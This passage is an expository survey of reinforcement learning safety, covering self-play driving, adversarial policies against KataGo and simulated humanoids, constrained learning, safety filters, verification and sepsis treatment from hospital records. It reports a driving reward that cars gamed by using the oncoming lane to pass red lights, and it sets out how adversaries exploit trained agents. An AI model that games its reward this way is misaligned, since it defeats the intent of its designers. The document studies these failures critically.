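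Cornelisse and colleagues propose the human data as a replacement for Gigaflow's nine reward terms, which they consider laborious to tune. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call the same reward minimalistic. The Tartu results support Cornelisse and colleagues, since a team that wrote a similar reward ended up with cars that used the oncoming lane to pass red lights, but nobody has yet shown that 30 minutes of human recordings would have prevented this.

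### From object lists to cameras

Replacing the object list with camera images makes self-play much slower, because the simulator has to draw the scene for every car and a larger network has to process it. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, got around this in three stages:

1. They trained a small teacher policy by self-play on object lists, much as Gigaflow does.
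2. A student policy then drove every car in a simulator called Gigapixel, which draws vehicles as plain boxes and lanes as strips. At each step the teacher showed what it would have done from the same position, and the student learned to copy it.
3. They adjusted the part of the student that processes images, using pairs of real photographs and box drawings of the same scene. The part that plans the route stayed fixed.

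In a test with a smaller network, learning by copying a teacher took about 3,000 times fewer steps to reach a given score than reinforcement learning from images.

On HUGSIM, a benchmark that rebuilds real streets from photographs, the student scored 38.5 out of 100, compared with 35.7 for the same kind of network trained to imitate people. On average, it completed only half of each route. On the most hostile scenes it did worse than the imitator, because it yielded to aggressive cars and then got stuck. When it collided, its average speed was 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the imitator. The box world has no debris, rain or glare, so the student could not learn to respond to them through self-play.

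The carmaker Xiaomi has tested the approach on real roads. *DriveZero* (2026), a report from its driving team, describes a policy that learned by PPO from an object list and scored 94.3 on the nuPlan test, compared with Gigaflow's 93.8. For real driving, the team retrained the policy with self-play, because replayed and rule-based cars do not respond as people do. They also added faulty output from real perception software to the training. The policy then controlled a small fleet in real traffic, including on a crowded city road. This is a clear advance on 2024, when urban driving with reinforcement learning had got no further than simulators and confined trials. But the team reports neither the distance driven nor how often a person had to take over, so the trial does not establish a failure rate.

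### The mileage argument

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how far a driverless car would have to travel to prove that it was as safe as a human driver. Americans were dying in road crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car's death rate is no higher would take 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years to cover that distance. The test would take longer if someone died, and it would have to start again after any substantial change to the software.

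Simulating that distance in Gigaflow would cost about $2,200 at the rate paid for training. Those miles would bound the death rate only in Gigaflow's simulated traffic, where no one is drunk and every sensor works. Developers have therefore looked for ways to reduce the number of miles needed or learn more from each one.

One option is to count events that are more common than deaths. Human drivers have one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, so a car would need to drive about 2.5 million km without such a crash to show that it matches the human rate. A modest fleet can drive that far in a few months. However, this is weaker evidence of safety than counting deaths, because a car that avoids minor crashes could still be prone to rare, deadly mistakes.

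Simulation can also focus on dangerous situations. If a risky cut-in happens once every 10,000 miles, 27,500 simulated cut-ins test that hazard as much as 275 million miles of ordinary driving would. Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train simulated cars to create such situations, and reported in 2023 that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast. The mileage calculation depends on knowing how often the situation occurs in reality and on simulated drivers who behave like real ones. Human-like policies such as SPACER could help make the drivers realistic, but they do not show how often the situation occurs.

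A safety case combines all this evidence in a written argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use, such as motorway driving in dry weather. It backs each claim with tests, analysis or driving records. A developer might argue that the car detects pedestrians reliably, that a separate system brakes if the main one fails, and that the remaining risk is below a set limit. Because the argument combines several kinds of evidence, no single piece has to be as convincing as 275 million miles of driving.

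Critics answer that such arguments cover only the hazards somebody thought of. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that most surprises on the road may come from a huge number of different events, each extremely rare. If there are a million kinds of surprise and each occurs once in ten billion miles, a car meets one every 10,000 miles on average. Fixing the hundred kinds that a test fleet met would barely change that rate. More simulation does not solve the problem if nobody has put those events into the simulator. The red-light hack is a small example, since the Tartu simulator would have recorded the manoeuvre as lawful however many miles it ran.

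### Commercial use and approval

Companies that build driverless vehicles describe reinforcement learning as one part of a larger system. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2023), Lu and colleagues at Waymo combined reinforcement learning with imitation of human drivers and cut failures in the most difficult test scenes by 38% compared with imitation alone. This research result came from simulation and does not show what Waymo's taxis use.

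*Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* (Snyder, 2026) describes how General Motors trains policies by reinforcement learning in Boxworld, a simplified traffic simulator. The trained policy then teaches a second network that works from sensor data, much as in Gigapixel. Thirty minutes of this teaching can replace 12 hours of reinforcement learning. Snyder, the company's director of AI research, presents the work as a way to handle the rarest 1% of situations and describes a different approach for everyday driving. He also says it is an open question how close a written reward function can get to human driving.

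The truck-software company PlusAI uses self-play to create difficult traffic for its driving system, SuperDrive. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of ordering 60% of the simulated drivers to change lanes at the same moment. SuperDrive also learns from more than 7 million miles of expert human driving. The learned planner proposes several paths, and a safety filter called Guardrails rejects any that fail collision checks or break other basic limits. The company says that even the smartest learning system "isn't a safety case on its own". It also claims that SuperDrive's safety is moving beyond human capability, but it gives no crash rate.

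Approval rules apply to a vehicle however its software learned to drive. In the European Union, which includes Estonia, a 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires the manufacturer to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Authorities also check the manufacturer's safety management and test the vehicle. As a guide, the regulation gives a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, so manufacturers have to rely partly on simulation and analysis. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the standard at a careful and competent human driver, which is stricter than the average driver whose death rate Kalra and Paddock used.

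In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets federal safety standards, and the states control much of driverless operation. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment. A company with a driving policy learned by self-play would have to pass through all three stages there and gather evidence on real roads at each one. Its billions of simulated kilometres would not count as experience.

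## A learned controller with a safety backup: what a guarantee covers

Gigaflow's average of 3 million km between incidents applies only to the careful traffic where its cars were tested. It doesn't limit how badly the policy can do in other situations, and an opponent who can choose the situation may find one where the policy nearly always fails. Researchers have shown this by training adversarial policies, which are agents whose only goal is to beat one particular trained agent.

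### Opponents that win by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned competitive games by self-play. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finishing line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games. They froze the runner's policy and used PPO to train a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's training. The new blocker won 86% of games without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over even though the two never touched.

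The runner did much better against this adversary when the blocker's position was hidden, winning 99% of games, but its losses to the normal blocker rose from 47% to 78%. The adversary was therefore winning by influencing what the runner observed. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unusual behavior alone does not explain the effect. The harmful postures are rare, and finding them took training.

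An adversarial policy therefore proves that a failure exists but gives little evidence of how often it would happen by chance. A warehouse robot may never meet anything like that blocker. An agent that trades against other firms or defends a computer network is at greater risk, because its opponents gain from finding its mistakes.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Even when Gleave and colleagues included normal opponents in the retraining to preserve the runner's performance against them, the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%. They then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the original had, this time by tripping the runners up.

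### KataGo: a superhuman player with a blind spot

The humanoids were not especially good at their games, so a stronger agent might not have had this weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations and uses its network to judge the positions they lead to. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

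The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched program. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically predicted a win with more than 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

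The table gives this second adversary's results against KataGo without the patch.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps, but it is not a practical defence because at 10 million visits one move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

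The adversary loses to amateurs, but its strategy is simple enough for people to learn. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring was already forming. The adversary then won none of 50 games against the new version at only 32 visits. After further training against the new version, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

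Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training fresh adversaries against each.

| Defence | Search per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 version | 512 visits | 91% |
| Same version, different adversary | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Ring positions in self-play, May 2024 version | 65,536 visits | 56% |
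| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 visits | 81% |
| Same program, different adversary | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The 91% came from a new attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. All the other adversaries in the table used variations on the ring. A person who has learned to spot the ring finds the variations no harder to handle, but KataGo's defence did not carry over from one to the next. Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may rarely encounter such rings.

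The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But each defence worked well only against attacks that the program had trained on. Success against known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a program will withstand a new one, even if no human can beat it in a normal game.

### Constrained learning limits the average

If a good average score is not enough, the obvious remedy is to make safety a requirement. The most common way is to add a cost to the decision process, separate from the reward, and limit its expected total. The result is a constrained Markov decision process. If V(π) is the expected return of a policy π, C(π) its expected total cost and d the limit, the task is to

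maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Most algorithms turn this into ordinary reinforcement learning with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price on cost. The policy maximises

V(π) − λ ( C(π) − d )

and after each batch of episodes the algorithm adjusts the price:

λ ← max( 0, λ + β ( C(π) − d ) )

Here β is a small step size. With a limit of 25, a measured cost of 35 and β = 0.01, λ rises by 0.1, so each unit of cost takes an extra 0.1 points off the policy's score. λ keeps rising until the cost drops below 25, and then λ falls.

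The limit applies only to the average cost. Suppose one delivery robot scrapes a wall on every trip, at a cost of 0.01, and another has a 1% chance per trip of a crash that costs 1. Both have an expected cost of 0.01 per trip, so the constraint treats them as equally safe. Yet over 10,000 trips, the second robot would crash about 100 times, while the first would only scrape walls.

Setting the limit to zero removes this loophole. Costs are never negative, so the average can be zero only if practically every episode has zero cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025) tests constrained methods with a zero limit. Even with this limit, a model-free agent still learns which actions are costly by trying them.

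*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-length overview, warns that a policy may break the limit while the multiplier is still adjusting. Constrained policy optimisation tries to avoid this by checking each update in advance. It chooses the change in weights Δ that

maximises gᵀΔ subject to C(π) + bᵀΔ ≤ d and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

The vectors g and b estimate how return and cost respond to a small change in the weights. The matrix H measures how much the change alters the policy's behaviour, and δ sets the maximum. This method is more careful than using a multiplier, but it estimates g and b from sampled episodes and uses them in a straight-line approximation, so the real cost can still exceed the limit.

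### Violations in current benchmarks

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared constrained methods on eight simulated tasks, including steering around hazards and making a humanoid walk under a low ceiling, each at three levels of difficulty. Each method trained for 500 million steps with ten seeds. A policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode stayed below 25. The table shows how often each method's policy was safe across the 24 combinations of task and level, and how often it earned the most reward among the safe policies.

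| Method | How it treats cost | Safe | Best safe method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 of 24 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 of 24 |
| P3O | Adds a penalty that grows after violations | 71% | 8 of 24 |
| FOCOPS | Limits it at each policy update | 83% | 6 of 24 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Uses a multiplier | 96% | 2 of 24 |

PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable at meeting the limit but usually earned less reward than other safe methods. Part of that gap may come from tuning. On a block-pushing task, reducing PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian and two other methods to about 81, up from between 25 and 34. Every method did worse when learning from camera images, and on five of the eight tasks, none learned anything useful from them.

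Even the 96% refers to average costs. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports violations by episode for PPO-Lagrangian on a simulated driving task, with six trained policies and 200 episodes each. The cost exceeded the limit in 20.8% of episodes and exceeded four times the limit in 13.2%, so most violations were large. A policy whose cost was exactly four times the limit in 13.2% of episodes and zero in the rest would still satisfy a constraint on the average, because its average cost would be about half the limit.

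Violations also happen during training. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) proposes a newer method whose violation rate fell quickly on two simulated navigation tasks. With a four-legged robot and a racing car, the rate was low towards the end of training. On a real machine, each earlier violation could damage the robot.

### Safety filters and a braking example

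A safety filter checks individual actions, so it does not have to wait for an average to improve. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle D metres away, and its brakes can slow it by b metres per second every second. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 10 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², that is 10 metres. The spare distance is

h = D − v²/(2b)

The vehicle can stop in time as long as h is at least zero. Under full braking, h stays constant because the stopping distance and the distance to the obstacle shrink at the same rate. A filter that applies full braking as soon as h reaches zero will therefore prevent every collision with a stationary obstacle, whatever the policy proposes.

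Braking at the last moment is harsh, so engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a function such as h that is zero or more in safe states, together with a rule for how fast it may fall. A common rule is

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

which lets the vehicle use up its spare distance quickly when it has plenty and slowly when it has little. If the vehicle accelerates at u, the rate of change of h is −v − vu/b. With α = 0.5 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the rule works out as follows.

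| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance | What the filter requires |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | No acceleration |
| 20 m | 10 m | Braking of at least 2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m | Full braking, 5 m/s² |

If the policy proposes an action that breaks the rule, the filter replaces it with the closest one that doesn't. For systems with a limited number of states, a shield does the same job using a table of allowed actions that engineers compute in advance. A shield against falls would never let the corridor robot run, since any running step might end in a fall.

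The proof depends on the value of b. If wet ground halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 20 metres to stop. If the filter waits until the obstacle is 10 metres away before braking, the vehicle will hit it at about 7 m/s. The proof is still correct, but it assumes braking of 5 m/s². The filter also needs the right value of D, so it offers no protection from an obstacle that the sensors have missed.

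### Real-DRL: how the backup takes over

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) addresses the wet-road problem by recalculating the backup controller from the latest measurements every time the backup takes over. The system lets a policy learn on a physical robot while the backup controller keeps the robot safe. It builds on Simplex, an older engineering design in which a simple, trusted controller is ready to replace a complex one.

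The system has three parts: a learner, a backup based on a physics model, and a switch that transfers control of the robot between them. The designer writes the safety limits as inequalities on the robot's state, such as a minimum body height. The learner controls the robot only within a smaller region inside those limits. For example, if a pole on a cart has to stay within 10° of upright, the designer might have the backup take over at 7°. The remaining 3° allow for delays in the sensors, computer and motors.

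The backup then works in four steps:

1. It updates a linear model of the robot's motion around the current state.
2. It sets a target partway back to the centre, for example 3.5°.
3. It solves a set of matrix inequalities to find a gain matrix F, and then applies the action F × (state − target) at each step. If the model is accurate enough, any solution keeps the robot within its safety limits and its motors within their range.
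4. When the state is safely back inside the learner's region, the learner takes over again.

The learner is model-free and can use any standard off-policy algorithm, such as DDPG. It stores its own actions in one memory and the backup's in another, because the backup rarely intervenes and random sampling from a single memory would seldom pick its actions. The closer the robot is to its limits, the more of each training batch comes from the backup's memory. For example, with batches of five and a danger score from 0 to 1, two samples come from that memory when the score is 0.4, and all five when it is 1.

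The safety guarantee comes from the backup and the switch, so it does not depend on the learner's weights. The learner can change after every episode without affecting the proof, whereas testing would have to start again after each change.

### Real-DRL: what the experiments found

Mao and colleagues first trained a four-legged robot's policy in simulation at 0.6 m/s, then had the real robot walk indoors at 0.35 m/s. They compared Real-DRL with their earlier method, Phy-DRL, whose safety proof assumes that the gap between simulation and reality is manageable. Real-DRL kept the real robot within its limits, but the Phy-DRL policy did not, even though its training had included random friction and delays. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, or five minutes of walking, Real-DRL's learner could walk safely with the backup switched off.

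They then added disturbances that the learner had never encountered. These were random changes to its commands, a load of about 1.8 kg dropped onto its back, a kick, a push from the side and a computer fault that blocked or delayed commands. The robot stayed safe under three combinations of these disturbances. These few demonstrations cannot show that the failure rate is low, so the claim of assured safety rests mainly on the proof.

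In a simulated test, uneven terrain and patches of ice made the ground harder to predict. The robot had to pass four waypoints without falling or hitting an obstacle. Mao and colleagues compared the methods after 4,500 training episodes.

| Method | Outcome | Waypoints | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLF-DRL | Fell | 0 | – | – |
| Phy-DRL | Collided | 1 | – | – |
| Runtime assurance | Fell | 2 | – | – |
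| Neural Simplex | Collided | 2 | – | – |
| Backup controller alone | Succeeded | 4 | 55.5 s | 26,818 J |
| Real-DRL | Succeeded | 4 | 45.3 s | 21,742 J |

Runtime assurance and neural Simplex also have a backup controller, so having a backup was not enough. According to Mao and colleagues, such backups become unreliable when conditions differ greatly from their physics model. Real-DRL's own backup completed the course without any learning, and adding the learner cut the time by 18% and the energy by 19%. Those savings may justify the training for a robot that crosses rough ground every day, but the backup alone might be enough for occasional use.

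On a simulated pole and cart, the backup took over less often as the learner improved, and rarely after 50 episodes. Learning from the backup's actions also made training faster and more stable.

### How much can be unknown

Mao and colleagues say that Real-DRL assures safety against "unknown unknowns", meaning conditions that nobody predicted or modelled. The proof supports a narrower claim. It describes the robot's motion while the backup is in control as

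e(t+1) = A e(t) + B a(t) + w(t)

where e is the distance from the target, a is the action, and A and B come from the physics model. The last term, w, is everything that the model leaves out, such as a kick, ice or a worn motor. The proof does not need to know the cause of w, but it assumes that its size stays below a fixed bound. The bound is tighter for a backup that corrects errors slowly.

The guarantee therefore covers unexpected events that are small enough, which may include a light push. A violent push may not satisfy the assumption, even if engineers have modelled pushes in detail. On perfectly smooth ice, there may be no action that keeps a robot upright, in which case no controller can guarantee its safety.

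Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail outdoors. They add a mechanism that estimates w from live measurements and, when w grows too large, computes extra actions to compensate. This extends the range of conditions the robot can handle, but safety then also depends on how quickly and accurately the mechanism estimates w, since a sudden fall can be over before the estimate reflects it.

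The proof also depends on the sensors measuring the state correctly and the computer solving the matrix inequalities in time. The limits must include everything that matters, because a robot that keeps its body at the right height can still step on someone's foot.

### Do filters make agents too cautious?

Critics often object that filters block useful actions along with dangerous ones. In the corridor, with γ = 0.9, a shield that bans running lowers the robot's return from about 10.5 to 10, a loss of 5%. Any other method that ruled out falls would also lose this 5%. With γ = 0.99, walking is the best policy anyway, so the shield does not lower the return.

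*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves a general version of this. If a filter blocks every unsafe action and interferes as little as possible, an agent that trains with it eventually performs as well as the best policy that obeys the same hard limits. On the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, agents with a valid filter had no violations and earned at least as much reward as the baselines.

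Real filters are not ideal, because engineers have to allow for what they don't know. Suppose a vehicle's sensors reach only 20 metres ahead. A filter that assumes braking of 5 m/s² can allow a speed of 14 m/s. One that always assumes a wet road has to limit the vehicle to 10 m/s, which is 29% slower than necessary on a dry day. Measuring the road's grip would recover most of that speed, but a wrong measurement could cause a crash.

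Whether engineers add the filter before or after training also matters. An agent trained without the filter may head for a narrow gap and get stuck there when the filter stops it. An agent trained with the filter can learn to take another route. The proof applies to agents trained with the same filter they will use later.

The measured results give the objection only limited support. Real-DRL was faster than its backup alone, although that comparison does not show how much performance the learner lost because of the switch. In the *CRAX* tests, PPO-Lagrangian gave up a lot of reward even without a filter, so caution is a problem for constrained learning too. The objection is strongest where engineers know the system poorly and have to leave wide margins, but that is also where an unfiltered policy is hardest to trust.

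### Proving facts about the network itself

A filter makes it unnecessary to know what the network will do. Formal verification instead tries to prove that the network's output meets a condition for every input in a chosen region. For example, it might prove that the network commands full braking whenever the speed is above 10 m/s and the distance is below 10 metres. A proof covers every point in that region, including any that a test of millions of points could miss.

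Exact proofs are hard even for simple networks. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate such a condition is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

Anyone can check a violation by running the network on the input that causes it, but finding one is harder. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and once these settings are fixed, the network is a linear function that standard methods can analyse quickly. However, two layers of 64 units have 2¹²⁸ possible settings, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and no known method is fast for every network. ReLU units can imitate logic gates, so such a method would also quickly solve every case of Boolean satisfiability, a logic problem with no known fast general solution.

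In practice, verification tools avoid checking most of these settings by calculating bounds. Take a network that adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so a simple upper bound on the sum is 2. The true maximum is 1, because only one unit can be on at a time. A tool can find this maximum by splitting the range at zero and checking each half. It can also bound the two units from above by the lines (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1.

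α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification competition, combines these two ideas. It passes straight-line bounds through the network and splits the problem where they are too loose. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the rules. A tool earned 10 points for proving a condition or finding a real violation, nothing if it ran out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. One mistake therefore cancelled 15 correct results.

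The networks in the competition vary widely in size. The ACAS Xu networks, which give collision-avoidance advice to drones, are among the smallest, with 300 ReLU units each, while VGG-16, an image classifier, has about 138 million weights. Both have been in the competition for several years, including 2025. Gigaflow's six million parameters are well within that range, but the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A useful condition for a driving policy would have to cover a huge variety of traffic, whereas conditions for image classifiers usually cover small changes to one picture.

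Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and two programs can round the same network's calculations differently. In 2026 the organisers let a reported violation overturn another tool's proof only if it broke the condition with no tolerance allowed, when checked in one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this rule does not settle the closest cases. A designer can avoid most of them by proving a slightly stricter condition than the machine needs.

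### From one decision to a whole drive

Proving that a network brakes when an obstacle is close does not prove that the vehicle will stop. Earlier decisions may have brought it there too fast. Closed-loop verification therefore checks the network and the machine together:

1. Start with a set of possible states, such as all speeds from 9 to 10 m/s and all distances from 40 to 50 metres.
2. Bound the actions that the network can choose anywhere in that set.
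3. Use a model of the vehicle to bound the states that those actions can lead to.
4. Repeat from the new set, and check at each step that it contains no collision.

The bounds have to include every possible state, so they usually include some impossible ones too. This error compounds. If each step makes the set 5% too wide, the set will be about 11 times its true width after 50 steps, or two and a half seconds at 20 decisions a second. The check may then report that a collision is possible when it isn't. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces helps but multiplies the computation.

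The competition's original file format could not express conditions that use the same network more than once, as closed-loop checks do. Its 2026 replacement supports several networks and nonlinear formulas, which should make such problems easier to share between tools. A closed-loop proof would still depend on a model of the vehicle, as the braking filter's proof does.

Verification also needs a condition that can be written as a formula. "The robot's body stays above a certain height" can be written as one inequality. There is no such formula for "KataGo never makes a losing move from a winning position", because working out which positions are winning is the problem that its network and search are meant to solve.

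## Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records

A safety filter for a walking robot can check within a fraction of a second whether the robot's body is too low. In intensive care, the main outcome is the patient's survival, which may not be known for weeks. No hospital would let an untrained agent practise on patients, so researchers have turned to offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from records of past treatment.

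Much of this work concerns sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs and plays a part in about one in five deaths worldwide. Doctors treat the infection with antibiotics and keep blood flowing to the organs with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little treatment can leave the organs short of oxygen, while too much fluid can harm them. Doctors disagree about the right balance, so hospital records contain many different treatments for similar patients, which an agent can compare.

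### How the AI Clinician works

The best-known system is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They started with 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at a Boston teaching hospital and turned the records into a Markov decision process:

1. They divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps, so each patient has at most 18. A step contains 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
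2. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 patient states.
3. Fluids and vasopressors each have five dose levels, from none to the highest quarter of doses, which makes 25 possible actions.
4. The team counted how often each action in each state led to each other state. They ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which kept the policy to treatments that doctors had used reasonably often.
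5. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with nothing in between. The discount factor was 0.99.
6. An algorithm called policy iteration, which evaluates a policy, improves it and repeats, found the best action for each state.

The result is a table of 750 recommendations based on 18,750 estimates, one for each state-action pair. It contains no neural network, so it is not deep reinforcement learning. The method is model-based, because the policy is computed from learned transition probabilities. The 13,666 training patients supplied about 14 steps each, or roughly ten steps per estimate on average. Many estimates are based on far fewer, because doctors favour some doses over others.

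Deep versions don't have to sort every patient into one of 750 groups. Raghu and colleagues had already applied a deep network to sepsis records in 2017, and others have followed. Purwanti, Kasih and Arisgraha used a "dueling double" deep Q-network in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*. "Double" means that one network picks the best action and another estimates its value, which reduces overestimates. "Dueling" means that the network estimates the value of the patient's state separately from the advantage of each treatment. These agents are model-free, but they learn from the same kind of records, and researchers have the same difficulty judging them.

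### An improbably good score

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the AI Clinician, chose one using Boston patients they had held back from training, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units. On a scale from −100 to 100, they estimated the value of the doctors' treatment at 56.9 and that of the AI Clinician's policy at 84.5. The policy recommended less fluid than doctors gave and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% under the doctors' actual treatment. Patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones had the lowest death rate.

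Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give a rough way to convert such values into death rates. Three of the AI Clinician's developers were among the paper's authors. If a share m of patients dies and records last T steps on average, the value is about

V = γᵀ × 100 × (1 − 2m)

With γ = 0.99 and T = 14, the doctors' score of 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients in the test records who died in hospital. The AI Clinician's score of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate between 1% and 2%. A tenfold fall in deaths from adjusting two treatments would be extraordinary, so the AI Clinician's score is a reason to question how the team estimated it.

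### Importance sampling

Nobody had treated a patient according to the AI Clinician's policy, so its score had to come from off-policy evaluation. The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends:

estimated value = (1/N) × sum over patients of wR

w = product over steps of [ π(a | s) ÷ β(a | s) ]

N is the number of patients and R is a patient's return. At each step, π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received, and β(a | s) is the probability that doctors would choose it.

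Suppose a policy always recommends one treatment in each state, doctors choose that treatment half the time, and each patient's treatment has two steps. A quarter of patients receive the recommended treatment at both steps. Each of them gets a weight of 1/0.5 × 1/0.5 = 4, and everyone else gets zero, so the matching quarter represents the whole group. With enough patients and correct probabilities, the estimate is right on average.

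The estimate becomes less reliable as records get longer. If doctors match the policy 80% of the time at each of 18 steps, only 0.8¹⁸, or 1.8%, of patients match throughout. That leaves about 180 patients out of 10,000, each counted as 56 patients. If doctors match it 50% of the time, only one patient in 262,144 matches throughout, so a hospital with 10,000 patients will almost certainly have none. If one did match and survived, the estimated value would be about 2,600 on a scale with a maximum of 100.

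Gottesman and colleagues had this problem with their own sepsis policy. Estimates from the plain method were wrong by many orders of magnitude. Weighted importance sampling, which Komorowski and colleagues used, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This keeps the estimate within the possible range but makes it biased. For example, if only one patient matches, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

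Of the 3,855 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' test data, only 25 on average received treatment that matched the learned policy throughout. Their records were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched the care of only 167 patients. If all 25 had survived, the rule of three would put the death rate below 12%, and only for patients with similarly short stays. That is a weak bound, since the death rate for the whole group was 21%.

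Komorowski and colleagues kept more patients in the calculation by treating their policy as if it followed its own recommendation 99% of the time and chose another treatment 1% of the time. A patient whose treatment departs from the policy then keeps a little weight. If the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 treatments, a single departure cuts the weight by a factor of about 2,400. Recommending two or three acceptable doses instead of one would help more, because more patients' treatments would match the policy. Gottesman and colleagues suggest this partly because it also leaves the final choice to the doctor.

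### Sicker patients get more treatment

Even many matching patients would not be enough if doctors had chosen treatments for reasons missing from the data. The table shows an invented example in which a drug reduces deaths among both mildly and severely ill patients.

| Patients | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 90 of 900 died (10%) | 8 of 100 died (8%) |
| Severely ill | 50 of 100 died (50%) | 360 of 900 died (40%) |
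| All | 140 of 1,000 died (14%) | 368 of 1,000 died (37%) |

An agent that cannot tell the two groups apart will estimate that the drug more than doubles the risk of death, because doctors mostly gave it to people who were already likely to die. This is called confounding. Comparing patients of equal severity removes it, but only if the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. A doctor may have acted on something seen at the bedside that nobody recorded. As Gottesman and colleagues point out, no statistical test can show that the records are complete in this sense, so people who know the disease have to judge whether they are.

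Sorting patients into groups can also discard information in the records. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states and trained a policy, then repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies matched the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, the match fell to 14%. Two policies trained on the same patients with the same algorithm would therefore usually recommend different treatments.

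Confounding also weakens the finding that patients did best when their doses matched the AI Clinician's. Gottesman and colleagues plotted death rates against the gap between the actual and recommended doses for three policies: one learned from records, one that chose doses at random and one that always recommended no treatment. All three produced similar curves, with the lowest death rate where the gap was zero. For the no-treatment policy, the gap is the dose the patient received, so the curve shows only that patients on high doses die more often. The other curves look similar because most dose levels are tiny compared with the highest.

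### Why rare treatments look too good

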